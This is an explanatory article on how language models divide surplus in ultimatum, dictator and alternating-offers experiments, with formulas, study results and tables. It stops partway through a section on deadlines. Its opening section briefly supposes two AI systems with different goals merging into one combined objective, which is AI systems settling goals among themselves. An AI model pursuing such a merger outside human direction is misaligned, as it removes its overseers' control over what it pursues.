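# How language-model agents divide surplus in bargaining experiments, and what this implies for merging AI systems

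## Bargaining games and how a division is scored

In a bargaining experiment, two parties decide how to divide something they can have only if they agree. Economists have run these experiments with human subjects since the early 1980s, mostly for small sums of money. Since 2022 researchers have also run them with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The models have proposed and rejected splits of ten dollars, haggled over the price of a building and negotiated job contracts with copies of themselves, other models and people.

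How language models bargain matters partly because companies increasingly let them make decisions on their own. It also bears on the more speculative question of how two AI systems with different goals might merge into one system that pursues a combination of both. Each goal would need a bargaining weight, the number that multiplies it in the combined objective. The weights would determine how much each side gains from the merger, much as a price determines how much a buyer and a seller each gain from a sale. How language models split money is therefore some evidence of how they would agree on weights. The strength of that evidence depends first on what each experiment measured.

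### Surplus and shares

In a simple bargaining game, a seller will accept no less than 225 dollars for a bicycle and a buyer will pay no more than 235. These are their reservation prices, the worst price each would accept. The disagreement point is what each party gets if they fail to agree. Here, the seller keeps the bicycle and the buyer keeps the money. The surplus is their combined gain from a deal compared with the disagreement point, which is 10 dollars in this example. At a price of 228 dollars, the seller gains 3 and the buyer gains 7, so the seller gets 30% of the surplus and the buyer gets 70%.

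Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, a set of negotiation tests that they adapted from business-school cases, give the general formula. If u is the value of the agreement to a party and d the value of its disagreement point, then

share of party 1 = (u₁ − d₁) / [(u₁ − d₁) + (u₂ − d₂)].

The same price can therefore give the seller very different shares of the surplus. If another buyer had already offered the seller $227, the seller's reservation price would rise to $227, the surplus would shrink to $8, and a sale at $228 would give the seller $1, or 12.5% of the surplus. If an agreement creates no surplus, the share is undefined.

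### The games

In the dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other must accept the division. The divider does not have to fear a refusal, so any amount they give away reflects their own preferences or their sense of what people expect.

The ultimatum game adds a veto to the dictator game. A proposer suggests a division, and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. The smallest share that a responder will accept is the acceptance threshold. Since the veto is the only difference between the two games, the gap between a player's offers in them shows how much of an ultimatum offer is meant to avoid rejection. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) make this comparison for ten language models in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, keeping the wording of the two prompts as close as they can.

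In the Nash demand game, two players simultaneously demand shares of a sum, and each gets what it demanded if the two demands fit within the sum. Otherwise, both get nothing. O'Connor (2019), in *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology*, analyzes a version with a sum of 10 and permitted demands of 3, 5 or 7. It has three equilibria, or pairs of demands where neither player would gain by changing only its own: 3 and 7, 5 and 5, and 7 and 3. The players get nothing if both demand 7, and they leave 4 unclaimed if both demand 3. Self-interest alone does not determine which equilibrium they reach, so the game shows which division the players expect of one another.

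In an alternating-offers game, a player who rejects a proposal makes the next one. Each delay shrinks the sum or brings a deadline closer, which gives the more patient player an advantage. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 play a minimal version with three turns instead of two.

In multi-issue negotiation, players settle several terms at once. In one PieArena case, a firm and a consultant must agree on a start date, a division, a city, a monthly salary, a signing bonus and a housing allowance. Up to a cap, the consultant values a dollar of signing bonus more than a dollar of salary, while the firm strongly prefers one division and city. Each side sees only its own valuations. A pair that trades concessions across terms has more to divide than a pair that compromises halfway on each one, so the game tests both whether players find such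 trades and who gains from them.

### What self-interest predicts and what people do

Game theorists solve the ultimatum game by backward induction, which means working out the last move first. If players care only about their own money, the responder accepts any positive offer, because rejecting it leaves them with nothing. The proposer foresees this and offers the smallest positive amount, so 100 dollars divided in whole-dollar steps is split 99 to 1. A responder who is indifferent between accepting and rejecting zero might also accept an offer of nothing, which gives a second solution of 100 to 0. Both solutions are subgame-perfect equilibria, meaning that each player's plan is the best one at every point the game could reach, including points it never does reach. A responder's vow to refuse anything below 50 fails that test, because keeping the vow after an offer of 30 would cost the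 responder 30 dollars.

*Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Kuilen, 2004) pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that human proposers offered 40% of the sum on average and that responders rejected 16% of offers. *Ultimatum game* (Tisserand, 2014) found a weighted average offer of 42.3% across 97 observations. The most common offer is an equal split, according to the summary of the human literature in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026). Average offers vary considerably between studies. Oosterbeek and colleagues cite a mean offer of 26% among 21 participants in Peru and 51% among 11 in Japan. Of their 75 results, 28 come from the United States.

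A proposer might offer 40% out of generosity or to avoid rejection. Suppose responders accept an offer of 20 out of 100 half the time and an offer of 40 95% of the time. The low offer then earns the proposer 40 on average and the high one earns 57, so even a selfish proposer would make the high offer. The dictator game helps to separate the two motives because the responder cannot reject the offer. *Social preferences across different populations* (Cochard, Le Gallo and colleagues, 2021) estimates mean offers of 42.6% in the ultimatum game and 30.6% in the dictator game, so the average offer is about 12 points lower without the veto. For the most developed economies in its data, the paper predicts offers of 38% with the veto and 21% without it. For the least developed, it predicts 42% and 36%, and the difference between those two offers is not statistically significant.

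Most human responders refuse offers of 20% or less. Economists often describe such refusals with a model by Fehr and Schmidt, in which the utility of a player who receives less than the other is its own payoff minus α times the difference. Accepting a share x then gives the responder a utility of x − α(1 − 2x), and rejecting gives zero, so the acceptance threshold is α/(1 + 2α). *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) applies this model to language models and gives a typical human range for α of 0.6 to 1.0. This implies thresholds between 27% and 33%, which is consistent with the refusals at 20%.

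### The Nash bargaining solution

The ultimatum game favours whoever moves first, and one may want a standard of division that does not depend on who moves first. Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), proposed the one that economists still use most. Of all feasible agreements, the Nash bargaining solution is the one that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point:

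maximise (u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂).

If each party's utility equals its gain in dollars, the product for the bicycle at a price p is (p − 225)(235 − p). A price of 228 gives 3 × 7 = 21. The product is largest at 230, where it is 5 × 5 = 25 and each party gets half of the surplus.

In Nash's own example, two boys, Bill and Jack, swap belongings without using money. Weiss and Helmedag reproduce the table of each item's value to each boy. Bill hands over a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, worth 8 to him and 9 to Jack. Jack hands over a pen, a toy and a knife, worth 4 to him and 20 to Bill. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60. If Bill kept the ball, which is worth 2 to him and 1 to Jack, the gains would be 14 and 4. Their sum would rise from 17 to 18, but their product would fall to 56. Nash's solution is the first trade, which has the higher product, although it neither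 maximises the total gain nor divides it equally.

The reason is that utility has no natural scale. If Bill's utility is measured in units half as large, all his gains double. Every product of gains doubles too, so the same trade still has the highest product. A rule that maximised the total gain, or one that equalised the gains, could select a different trade. The share formula has the same problem, because Bill's share is 12 out of 17, or 71%, only if one of his units counts for as much as one of Jack's. When the parties bargain over a price, dollars are the common unit. In multi-issue games, the experimenters create a common unit by assigning points to each term, and Zhu and colleagues state that they assume preferences can be expressed in points and added across issues.

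The solution follows from four axioms, one of which is indifference to units. The others require that the outcome be Pareto-efficient (no other outcome would make one party better off without making the other worse off), that parties in identical positions gain equally, and that removing options the parties would not have chosen does not change the outcome. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1950) also derived the solution from a model of the negotiation as a non-cooperative game.

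### Three scores

Experimenters report the size of the joint surplus, its division, and the rate of agreement. A good result on one does not imply a good result on another. When price is the only issue, the joint surplus is fixed, so any price between 225 and 235 yields the same 10 dollars. With several issues, it varies. In the consultant case, 23 pairs of business students reached a joint surplus of 0.874 on PieArena's normalised scale, while pairs of copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 0.960 and pairs of copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached 0.800. These figures do not measure how the pairs divided the surplus.

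Researchers often average shares over successful negotiations only, as Zhu and colleagues did in their main comparisons of GPT-5 with students, so the average ignores surplus lost when negotiations fail. An agent that takes 70% of the surplus in each deal but closes only 60% of its deals collects 42% of the available surplus. An agent that takes 50% and closes 95% collects more, 47.5%, despite its lower average share. A high agreement rate isn't always good either, since some agreements are worse than no deal. On PieArena's measure of whether a model respects its own walk-away value, most models scored close to 100%, but Baidu's ERNIE-4.5 scored 95.0%. Zhu and colleagues had already screened out models that didn't reliably walk away from a case in which no deal could benefit both sides.

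### How a language model plays

To have a language model play a game, the experimenter writes a prompt that sets out the model's role, the rules and the form of the reply, and a program turns the reply into a move. Araujo and Uhlig told each model that it had 10 dollars to distribute between itself and another AI model, explained what would happen if the other model accepted or refused, and asked how much it proposed and why. In three other versions, they replaced one or both parties with a human, so in two of the four versions the model advises a user instead of deciding for itself. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) uses prompts with less detail and has the model reply with a single whole number.

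Experimenters can test responders either by asking in advance for the minimum offer they would accept, which economists call the strategy method, or by presenting a fixed schedule of offers and recording the answer to each. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) uses a fixed schedule and also varies how many points the responder gets for rejecting an offer. One of its twelve models accepted every offer, even 10 points when rejecting guaranteed 40. In the ordinary game, where the responder gets nothing for rejecting, accepting every offer would have looked like a sound way to maximise points.

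In experiments with models, the stakes are usually only described in the prompt. The responder prompt in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) describes the 100 tokens at stake as having "real monetary value". Araujo and Uhlig named sums from 10 to 10,000 dollars, and Bianchi and colleagues went up to 10 billion. High-stakes experiments with humans are expensive. Polachek and colleagues based their design on one run in villages in Northeast India, where 20,000 rupees equaled about 1,600 hours of local wages. Both Oosterbeek and colleagues and Cochard and colleagues excluded human studies with hypothetical money. The average human offer of slightly above 40% therefore comes from people who stood to lose real money, and a model's offer is at best loosely comparable with it.

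Most models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Researchers therefore repeat each prompt in separate conversations. Araujo and Uhlig settled on 50 repetitions per combination of model, sum and player types after finding little variation in 100, and Polachek and colleagues used 150 per condition. Zhu and colleagues think of one model's runs as different individuals in a population. This is convenient for statistics, but 50 answers to one prompt are closer to 50 measurements of one subject, and a narrow error bar around them doesn't show that a paraphrased prompt would produce similar answers.

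The models' training data also includes writing about these games. Bianchi and colleagues found that GPT-4's reasoning sometimes mentioned the ultimatum game by name. Araujo and Uhlig examined the reasons their models gave and concluded that copying from the experimental literature played little or no part. Stated reasons are weak evidence for this, since a model could reproduce a split from the literature without mentioning the source.

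A negotiation, unlike a single offer, needs a live opponent. The opponent is a copy of the same model in self-play and a different model in cross-play. The two shares in self-play add up to 100% and belong to the same model, so its average over both roles is always 50%, however well it bargains. Self-play can still show how much surplus a model finds with a copy of itself, how often the two agree, and whether the seller or the first speaker does better. Only cross-play can show which model takes more from the other, and only if each plays both roles. In PieArena, every pair of models negotiated six times in each assignment of roles. Zhu and colleagues then used the differences in shares to estimate each model's skill separately from the advantages of speaking first and of holding the better role.

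## Offers and acceptance thresholds in ultimatum games

In the first ultimatum experiments with language models, researchers had the models predict what people would do. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023) gave each model a scene in which, for example, Mr. Wagner has 10 dollars and offers Ms. Huang 4, then measured how likely the model was to continue with "accept" or "reject". The study tested five OpenAI models that predate ChatGPT on every whole-dollar offer from 0 to 10, with 10,000 pairs of names. Only the largest model produced acceptance rates close to human ones, high for offers of half or more and low for offers of 0 or 1 dollar. The smaller models were about as likely to accept a bad offer as a good one. The largest model's answers also depended on the characters' titles. It predicted that a "Mr." would accept 2 dollars from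 a "Ms." 60% of the time, but that a "Ms." would accept 2 dollars from a "Mr." only 20% of the time. These are predictions about named people, so they don't show what the model would accept when playing for itself.

Kitadai, Rico Lugo and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI with High Reasoning Ability Replicate Human-like Decision Making*, compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 and gave GPT-4 three kinds of prompt: instructions alone, instructions with ten decisions by human players, and the same ten decisions with a reason attached to each. They concluded that better reasoning brings play closer to the theoretical solution for self-interested players, but their data support a weaker claim. With instructions alone, GPT-4 offered 50 of 100 coins almost every time, so switching to the stronger model did not by itself lower the offers. With the reasons added, the most common offer at most temperature settings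 was 40, which is the human average and far from zero. GPT-4 may also have simply imitated the examples, since they came from people. As a responder with examples in its prompt, GPT-4 accepted nearly everything above 20 coins but refused 10 or less, whereas a purely self-interested player would accept 10.

### Six models in both roles

Araujo and Uhlig asked models what they would do themselves, or what a user should do. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and five models that they could run on a laptop and whose parameters anyone can download. The five downloadable models were Google's Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters), a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger reasoning model R1, Mistral 7B, and two Llama models from Meta, with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters. The experiment combined four sums, from 10 to 10,000 dollars, with four pairings of AI and human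 players, giving 16 combinations. As responders, the models named the lowest share they would accept. The averages over all combinations were as follows.

| Model | Mean offer (% of the sum) | Mean acceptance threshold (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5 | 0.2 |
| Gemma | 23.2 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek | 33.1 | 16.5 |
| Large Llama | 44.1 | 10.0 |
| Mistral | 62.3 | 46.7 |
| Small Llama | 67.9 | 36.3 |

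GPT-5 mini came close to the self-interested prediction as both proposer and responder. Mistral and the small Llama offered more than half on average, which human proposers rarely do. All six models offered more than their own stated minimum for accepting, by 7 points for GPT-5 mini and 34 for the large Llama, so each offered more than necessary if the responder was a copy of itself.

The large Llama's average offer of 44% was similar to a human average, but its individual offers were not typical of people. Araujo and Uhlig report a standard error of 1.15 points over 1,500 answers, which implies a standard deviation of about 45 points, close to the maximum of 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. The model must therefore have made many offers near the two ends of the scale and few near its average.

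The models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026. Mistral 7B and both Llamas came out before 2025. No money changed hands, and a model has no obvious use for 10 dollars.

### Stakes, opponents and advice

If players care only about money, the share they offer should not depend on the sum. For four of the six models, the share fell as the sum grew. Each tenfold increase in the sum lowered the offer by about 5 percentage points for DeepSeek and Mistral, 9 for the large Llama and 13 for the small Llama. At that rate, the small Llama's offer falls from 83% of $10 to 44% of $10,000. GPT-5 mini's offers did not change with the sum, and Gemma's rose by almost 6 points per tenfold increase.

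The sum by itself explains little of the variation in offers. The identity of the players matters more, and it changes how the sum affects offers. This is clearest for DeepSeek, where Araujo and Uhlig's regression with all the interactions between sum and player types accounts for 94% of the variation in offers. According to the fitted values, DeepSeek offered a human about half of any sum, whether it was playing for itself or advising a user. It advised users to offer an AI 10%. When it played for itself against another AI, its offer fell from 54% of $10 to 6% of $10,000.

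Gemma did almost the reverse. Playing for itself, it offered humans 11% of 10 dollars and 29% of 10,000, but its offers to another AI fell from 50% to 5% as the sum rose. It advised users who faced an AI to offer next to nothing out of 10 dollars and about 86% of 10,000. Someone who knows the sum and the players can predict the offer well, but it is hard to name a preference that would produce all these offers. They look more like separate reactions to separate prompts than like one attitude towards sharing.

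The large Llama's offers differed most between playing for itself and advising a human. With 10 dollars at stake, its fitted offer was about 92% when it played for itself and about 20% when it advised a human. Three other models also advised users to offer less than they offered when playing for themselves: DeepSeek by 13 percentage points, GPT-5 mini by 10 and the small Llama by 5. Mistral and Gemma showed no significant difference.

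The 92% and 20% come from a regression that assumes advising has the same effect against both kinds of responder and at every sum. In the regression with all the interactions, the large Llama's offer to an AI at 10 dollars falls further when it advises, from 92% to 7%. A regression with only some of the interactions predicts an offer of 102%, which the rules forbid, so the exact values are not very reliable, though the direction of the effect is clear. The model may offer less when advising because it treats money as worthless to itself and valuable to its user. If so, the 92% is weak evidence of how it would bargain over something it had been told to care about, and its advice is a better guide to how it would bargain for somebody else.

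Acceptance thresholds also changed for the two Llama models, while GPT-5 mini's stayed at about 1% or below throughout and Mistral's stayed near half. The small Llama demanded at least half in three of the four pairings and much less when it played for itself against another AI. In that pairing, the large Llama's fitted threshold rose from 2% of $10 to 53% of $10,000, even though refusing the same share of a larger sum forfeits more money.

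### Caution as a reason for large offers

Araujo and Uhlig found that the models repeatedly cited the risk of refusal when explaining their offers. Mistral, for example, advised a user to keep $1 out of $10 and give the AI the other $9 so that it would accept. Some models wrongly called the game "zero-sum", although a refusal leaves both players with nothing. Others described a generous split as a Nash equilibrium, or appealed to tit-for-tat even though the game has only one round.

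Araujo and Uhlig have changed the emphasis of their account. In the Chicago version of January 2026, they suggest that training on human feedback, which rewards models for being helpful and polite, may make them too generous. They list lost payoffs as the third main result both in that version and in the abstract of their first version for the National Bureau of Economic Research. In the revised abstract, they write that the altruistic offers "actually reflect acceptance risk".

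How much could such a risk justify? Suppose a proposer meets one of the six models at random, does not know which, and each model accepts any offer at or above its mean threshold. An offer of 7.5%, which is GPT-5 mini's average, satisfies only GPT-5 mini. The proposer then keeps 92.5 one time in six and earns 15.4 on average. The same calculation for other offers gives this:

| Offer (%) | Models that accept | Proposer's average earnings (out of 100) |
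|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 1 of 6 | 15.4 |
| 17 | 4 of 6 | 55.3 |
| 37 | 5 of 6 | 52.5 |
| 47 | 6 of 6 | 53.0 |
| 50 | 6 of 6 | 50.0 |

An offer of 17% earns the proposer the most on average, but it is rejected a third of the time. An offer of 47% earns 2.3 points less on average and is always accepted. Even a mildly risk-averse proposer would choose the 47% offer, and an equal split earns only 3 points less than that. A proposer may therefore make a near-equal offer to avoid rejection, even if it doesn't care about fairness.

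The calculation depends heavily on who the responders are. If the proposer knows that one AI is playing another for 10 dollars, the fitted thresholds are 0.1% for GPT-5 mini, 2.4% for the large Llama, 19% for Gemma and DeepSeek, 23% for the small Llama and 46% for Mistral. An offer of 23% earns 64.2 on average because five of the six accept it, while an offer of 46%, which all six accept, earns 54. Guaranteeing acceptance therefore lowers average earnings by 10 points instead of 2, which makes the case for a near-equal offer much weaker.

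Caution does not justify offering more than half in either case. The small Llama offered 67.9% on average, leaving itself 32.1%, although every model in the group would have accepted 47%. An offer of 92% from the large Llama would be cautious only if it predicted that other AIs would refuse 80%, and its own average threshold was 10%. The reasons in the transcripts may be sincere, in whatever sense that applies to a model, and still rest on a badly wrong estimate. They may also be justifications for an offer the model would have made anyway. Araujo and Uhlig warn that a stated rationale does not establish that the offer came from a calculation.

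A model's offers can differ greatly from what it would accept as a responder. DeepSeek, for example, advised users to offer an AI 10%. When it played the AI responding to a human's offer, its fitted threshold was 27% when $10 was at stake and 13% when $10,000 was, so a copy of DeepSeek would have refused the offers it recommended. By Araujo and Uhlig's measure of lost earnings, this advice cost the user 100% of what was obtainable.

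That measure compares what a proposer earned with what it would have kept by offering exactly the responder's threshold. For an AI responder, the threshold is the model's own average for the same sum and players. For human responders, Araujo and Uhlig assume a threshold of 25%. Playing for itself against another AI, GPT-5 mini lost 8% of the obtainable payoff and the large Llama lost 96%. Against humans, GPT-5 mini lost 60%, mainly because its offers of 17% to 19% were below the assumed threshold and so counted as refused. Some people do accept offers of that size, so the loss would be smaller if the assumed acceptance rate rose gradually with the offer.

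The same all-or-nothing rule gives an odd result when GPT-5 mini advises a user bargaining against an AI. Its fitted offers there are 2% or less, yet the measured loss is 96%, so most of the offers must have fallen just short of a threshold of about 1%. The results still support the broad claim that these models do not maximise the proposer's earnings, but the individual percentages are less reliable.

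### Whether thresholds follow the payoffs

The random-opponent example treats a stated threshold as a commitment to accept or refuse, but the model might instead be repeating a number that often appears in writing about fair division. An experiment could test this by raising the responder's payoff for refusing, called its disagreement point. A responder that maximizes its points should raise its threshold by the same amount.

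*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports this test for twelve open-weight models. When refusing pays 40 of the 100 points, a responder should refuse anything below 40 and accept anything above. In ordinary play, a model's own proposers may never make the offers needed to test this, so the experiment presents every responder with the same nine offers, from 10 to 50 points, twenty times each, with and without the payment for refusing.

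One model, the only one in the group with special training in reasoning, put its threshold at 40, as the payoffs required. Two moved their thresholds part of the way, two moved theirs in the wrong direction, and three never showed a threshold. Another had no threshold in the ordinary game but showed one when the payoffs changed, at the human level instead of at 40.

This bears on the low thresholds in Araujo and Uhlig's data. A responder that accepts 1% of the sum may have worked out that something is better than nothing, or it may accept whatever it is offered. Both lead to the same choice when refusal pays zero, as it did in all their prompts. GPT-5 mini's written reasons often go through the backward induction, which favours the first explanation for that model, but the question is open for the others. A model that accepts any offer would bargain poorly whenever it had a good alternative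 to a deal, because it would ignore the alternative.

### Offers with and without a veto

The surest way to tell whether a generous offer is due to caution is to compare it with what the same player gives in the dictator game, where the recipient can't reject the split. Polachek and colleagues did this for ten models. A purely cautious proposer should give nothing in the dictator game, while a purely generous one should give the same amount in both games. Neither motive explains giving more in the dictator game than in the ultimatum game, since the possibility of rejection never makes a low offer safer.

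Half of the models offered more in the ultimatum game. The table gives their average ultimatum offers and the result of the comparison. In the Indian experiment that supplied the wording, human proposers offered 19%.

| Model | Mean ultimatum offer (%) | Larger than its dictator gift? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37 | No |
| GPT-4o | 34 | No |
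| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28 | Yes, except at the highest stake |
| GPT-4 | 23 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 20 | Yes |
| Kimi K1.5 | 6 | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | Yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2 | No |

Of the models discussed here, DeepSeek-R1 came closest to purely strategic play. It almost always gave nothing in the dictator game. In the ultimatum game its most common offer was 1 rupee, though it often offered more, and its written reasoning covered how little it could offer without provoking a refusal. In one transcript, with 20 rupees to divide, the reasoning starts with an offer of 1 rupee and moves up towards 4 or 5 after mentioning that people in experiments reject such low offers.

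Polachek and colleagues infer that the five models that gave more in the dictator game failed to distinguish a game with a veto from one without. The wording of the prompts could also explain this result. In both prompts, the experimenters point out that the smallest offer earns the proposer the most, but in the ultimatum prompt they add that a responder who wants money will accept any positive amount. The original experimenters chose this language because they wanted to see low offers. A model influenced by it has a reason to offer less in the ultimatum game, whatever it understands about vetoes. The five models that offered more in the ultimatum game did so despite this wording, so that half of the result is more convincing.

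The prompt wording also makes the offers harder to interpret. Every prompt begins with an instruction to respond as if human, so the models were at least partly imitating people. Polachek and colleagues repeated that instruction near the end of a second version of the ultimatum prompt, and offers rose for seven of the ten models. Nine of the ten also offered less after reading that they already owned 493 rupees, a detail that made no significant difference to the human participants.

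Higher stakes lowered human offers in the original experiment. Of the ten models, only Gemini 1.5 Pro made steadily lower offers across the five stakes, from 20 to 200,000 rupees, and it was already offering far less than people did. The other nine models' offers either went up and down as the stake grew or barely changed. Araujo and Uhlig found a more consistent pattern, with four of six models becoming less generous as the sum grew.

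Related models also made different offers in the two experiments. GPT-5 mini offered 7.5% in one and GPT-5.1 offered 45% in the other, even though the second prompt contained an argument for offering as little as possible. DeepSeek's small model offered 33%, while DeepSeek-R1, whose output it was trained on, offered 4%. The differences could come from the models, the prompts or both, and nobody has tested both sets of models with both sets of prompts. Until someone does, one model's offer is weak evidence of what another model from the same company would offer.

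### Whether models are fairer than people

Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, reviews fifteen comparisons of language models with human players. Teo reports that models divide money more fairly than people do, and that in bargaining they make more equal offers and reject fewer unfair ones. The review relies largely on abstracts, and Teo could not extract the size of the difference for most of the comparisons.

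Its own table gives the claim limited support. Two of the seven entries on bargaining describe models as fairer or more considerate of the other player, and one of those two is about GPT-3.5 in the dictator game, where the other player cannot refuse the offer. The other five report a rough match with human behaviour, a movement towards the theoretical solution or, in one case, that GPT-4 was more coldly rational than people.

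Two of Teo's entries also differ from the papers they cite. Teo lists GPT-4 among the models in the study by Aher and colleagues, but they used GPT-4 only for a different task. Their ultimatum test measured acceptances, not offers, and its main result was that one model resembled people. Teo also cites Kitadai and colleagues in support of more equal offers and fewer rejections. GPT-4's equal splits under plain instructions fit the claim about offers, but under the same instructions both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 accepted offers less often than people did and became less likely to accept as the offer rose above half.

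In the newer experiments, whether models offer more than people depends on the human benchmark. Only four of the sixteen model averages in the two tables of offers (GPT-5.1, Mistral and the two Llamas) are higher than the worldwide human average of about 40%. Polachek and colleagues tested ten models with wording under which people offered 19%. Five of the models clearly offered more than that, two offered about the same and three offered less. This second comparison is better in that it uses nearly the same wording for people and models, but the people were dividing actual money and the models were not.

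An offer of 68% leaves the players exactly as unequal as an offer of 32%, so a larger offer is not always fairer. If fairness means closeness to an equal split, only GPT-5.1 and the large Llama have fairer averages than humans, whose average is 10 points from equal. The large Llama's average is close to equal because its very high offers offset its very low ones.

As responders, four of the six models Araujo and Uhlig tested had average acceptance thresholds below 20%, and most people refuse offers that low. These four accepted more inequality at their own expense than people do, while Mistral and the small Llama accepted less than people do.

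A player may make a "fair" offer out of either a dislike of inequality or altruism. A player who dislikes inequality wants the shares to be close, so it has no reason to give away more than half, whereas an altruist values the other player's money for its own sake and may give away nearly all of it. Dodivers and Rafaï (2025), in *Uncovering the Fairness of AI*, found that altruism explained ChatGPT-4o's choices in the dictator game better than a dislike of inequality did. When the roles change, a player who dislikes inequality will refuse a small share, while an altruist will accept it. The large Llama offers around 90% and has a low acceptance threshold, so it behaves like an altruist when it plays for itself. Mistral fits neither description, since it gives away 62% but accepts no less than 47%.

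The models also don't seem to be moving in one direction. Kitadai and colleagues concluded that better reasoning moves play towards the theoretical solution, and Shirado (2025) found that reasoning models cooperated less than other models across six economic games and were less inclined to enforce norms. The results for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini are consistent with that. But in the experiment by Polachek and colleagues, offers from OpenAI's models were 28% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 23% for GPT-4, 34% for GPT-4o and 45% for GPT-5.1, while offers from Google's models rose from 2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 38% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A prompt alone can also produce an average offer that looks human. In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, Guan, He and colleagues (2025) obtained a mean offer of 41% from agents with personas based on survey respondents.

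There appear to be no published ultimatum game results for the leading models of late 2026. The newest commercial models in these experiments, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025. The August 2026 benchmark is more recent, but its twelve models are open-weight and ran on a single consumer graphics card. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1 differ by almost 40 points, so the existing results are a poor basis for guessing what their successors would offer.

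## Whether the division follows deadlines, patience and information

Bargaining power is the advantage a party gets from the rules and circumstances, however well it plays. The proposer in an ultimatum game has almost all of it, but in most negotiations it is split more evenly. It comes mainly from making the last offer before a deadline, being able to wait longer than the other side, knowing something the other side does not, and having a better outside option, such as another buyer, which raises the party's disagreement point.

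Game theorists can calculate how deadlines, patience and information should each affect the division between players who care only about their own payoffs. An experimenter can then change one rule and check whether the shares move as predicted. An average offer is less informative. When the two sides are equally strong, an agent that always splits equally behaves just like one that divides according to bargaining strength, so the experimenter has to change the rules to tell them apart.

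### What the last offer and patience are worth

In a three-turn game over 10 dollars, Player 1 proposes a split, and Player 2 accepts it or proposes another. Player 1 then accepts or rejects that second proposal, and a rejection leaves both with nothing. A self-interested Player 1 accepts any positive amount on turn 3, so Player 2, foreseeing this, offers 1 dollar on turn 2 and keeps 9. Player 2 will therefore refuse anything below 9 on turn 1, and Player 1 ends up with about 1 dollar whatever it proposes. In the two-turn ultimatum game, Player 1 would have kept 9. The extra turn shifts most of the money to Player 2 because it gives Player 2 the last offer.

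The result is less extreme if payoffs shrink with each delay. Suppose two players divide 100 points over three stages, with Player 1 proposing in stages 1 and 3 and Player 2 in stage 2. Each stage of delay multiplies Player 1's payoff by 0.6 and Player 2's by 0.4. These multipliers are called discount factors, and the more patient player has the higher one. In stage 3, Player 1 can take all 100 points. Those points are worth 60 to Player 1 in stage 2, so Player 2 must offer 60 there and keeps 40. Those 40 points are worth 16 to Player 2 in stage 1, so Player 1 opens with an offer of 16 and Player 2 accepts.

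In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein solved the game without a deadline, in which the players alternate offers for as long as it takes. Let both have the discount factor δ, and let x be the share that a proposer gets in equilibrium. A responder who refuses will be the proposer in the next round and get x then, which is worth δx now. The current proposer must therefore offer δx and keeps the rest:

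x = 1 − δx, which gives x = 1/(1 + δ).

The first proposer gets 52.6% when δ = 0.9 and 66.7% when δ = 0.5. The more patient the two players are, the less it matters who starts, so a nearly equal split can come from pure self-interest. Unequal patience has a much larger effect. A first proposer with discount factor δ₁ who faces a player with discount factor δ₂ gets (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂), which is 94% when δ₁ = 0.9 and δ₂ = 0.4. In every case, the players agree in the first round because both can foresee what waiting would bring.

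### Whether models use the last offer

*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024) reports an early test of the three-turn game. Bianchi and colleagues wanted to know whether GPT-4 understood the ultimatum game or had only memorised its solution. They gave GPT-4 every whole-number offer from 0 to 10 twenty times, both as the second turn's decision in the ordinary game and as the third turn's decision in the longer one. In both cases, GPT-4 had to take the offer or get nothing. It accepted practically every positive offer in the ordinary game, but in the three-turn game it became less likely to accept as the offer shrank.

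Bianchi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 had learned the right answer to a famous game but could not apply it to an unfamiliar one. The experiment doesn't rule out another explanation, that a player might refuse a low counteroffer out of resentment after its own proposal was rejected. Their price-haggling results are more consistent with a fixed habit. GPT-4's proposals tended to lie halfway between the last two offers, and the final price rose with the seller's opening price (a rank correlation of 0.72). Buyers who valued the object at about ten times the seller's cost answered the seller's opening price with a higher one 41% of the time, compared with 11% for ordinary buyers. Splitting the difference makes the outcome depend on earlier offers, regardless of which side has more power.

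Models newer than GPT-4 handle the two-turn game with more than a memorised rule. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. In their bargaining game, one copy of a model sells a good to another copy. The good has a cost to the seller and a value to the buyer. They exchange price offers within a limit of two, four or six messages. The last message can only accept or reject, so the agent that starts can always make the last offer too. Delay doesn't reduce either agent's payoff. If both agents know the cost and the value, the starter should therefore take nearly all the surplus, whatever the limit.

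With two messages, GPT-5.1 played almost exactly as the theory predicts. Its sellers took 97.3% of the surplus when they started and 0.4% when the buyer started. With six messages, they took 74.5% and 32.6%, although the starter's power was the same.

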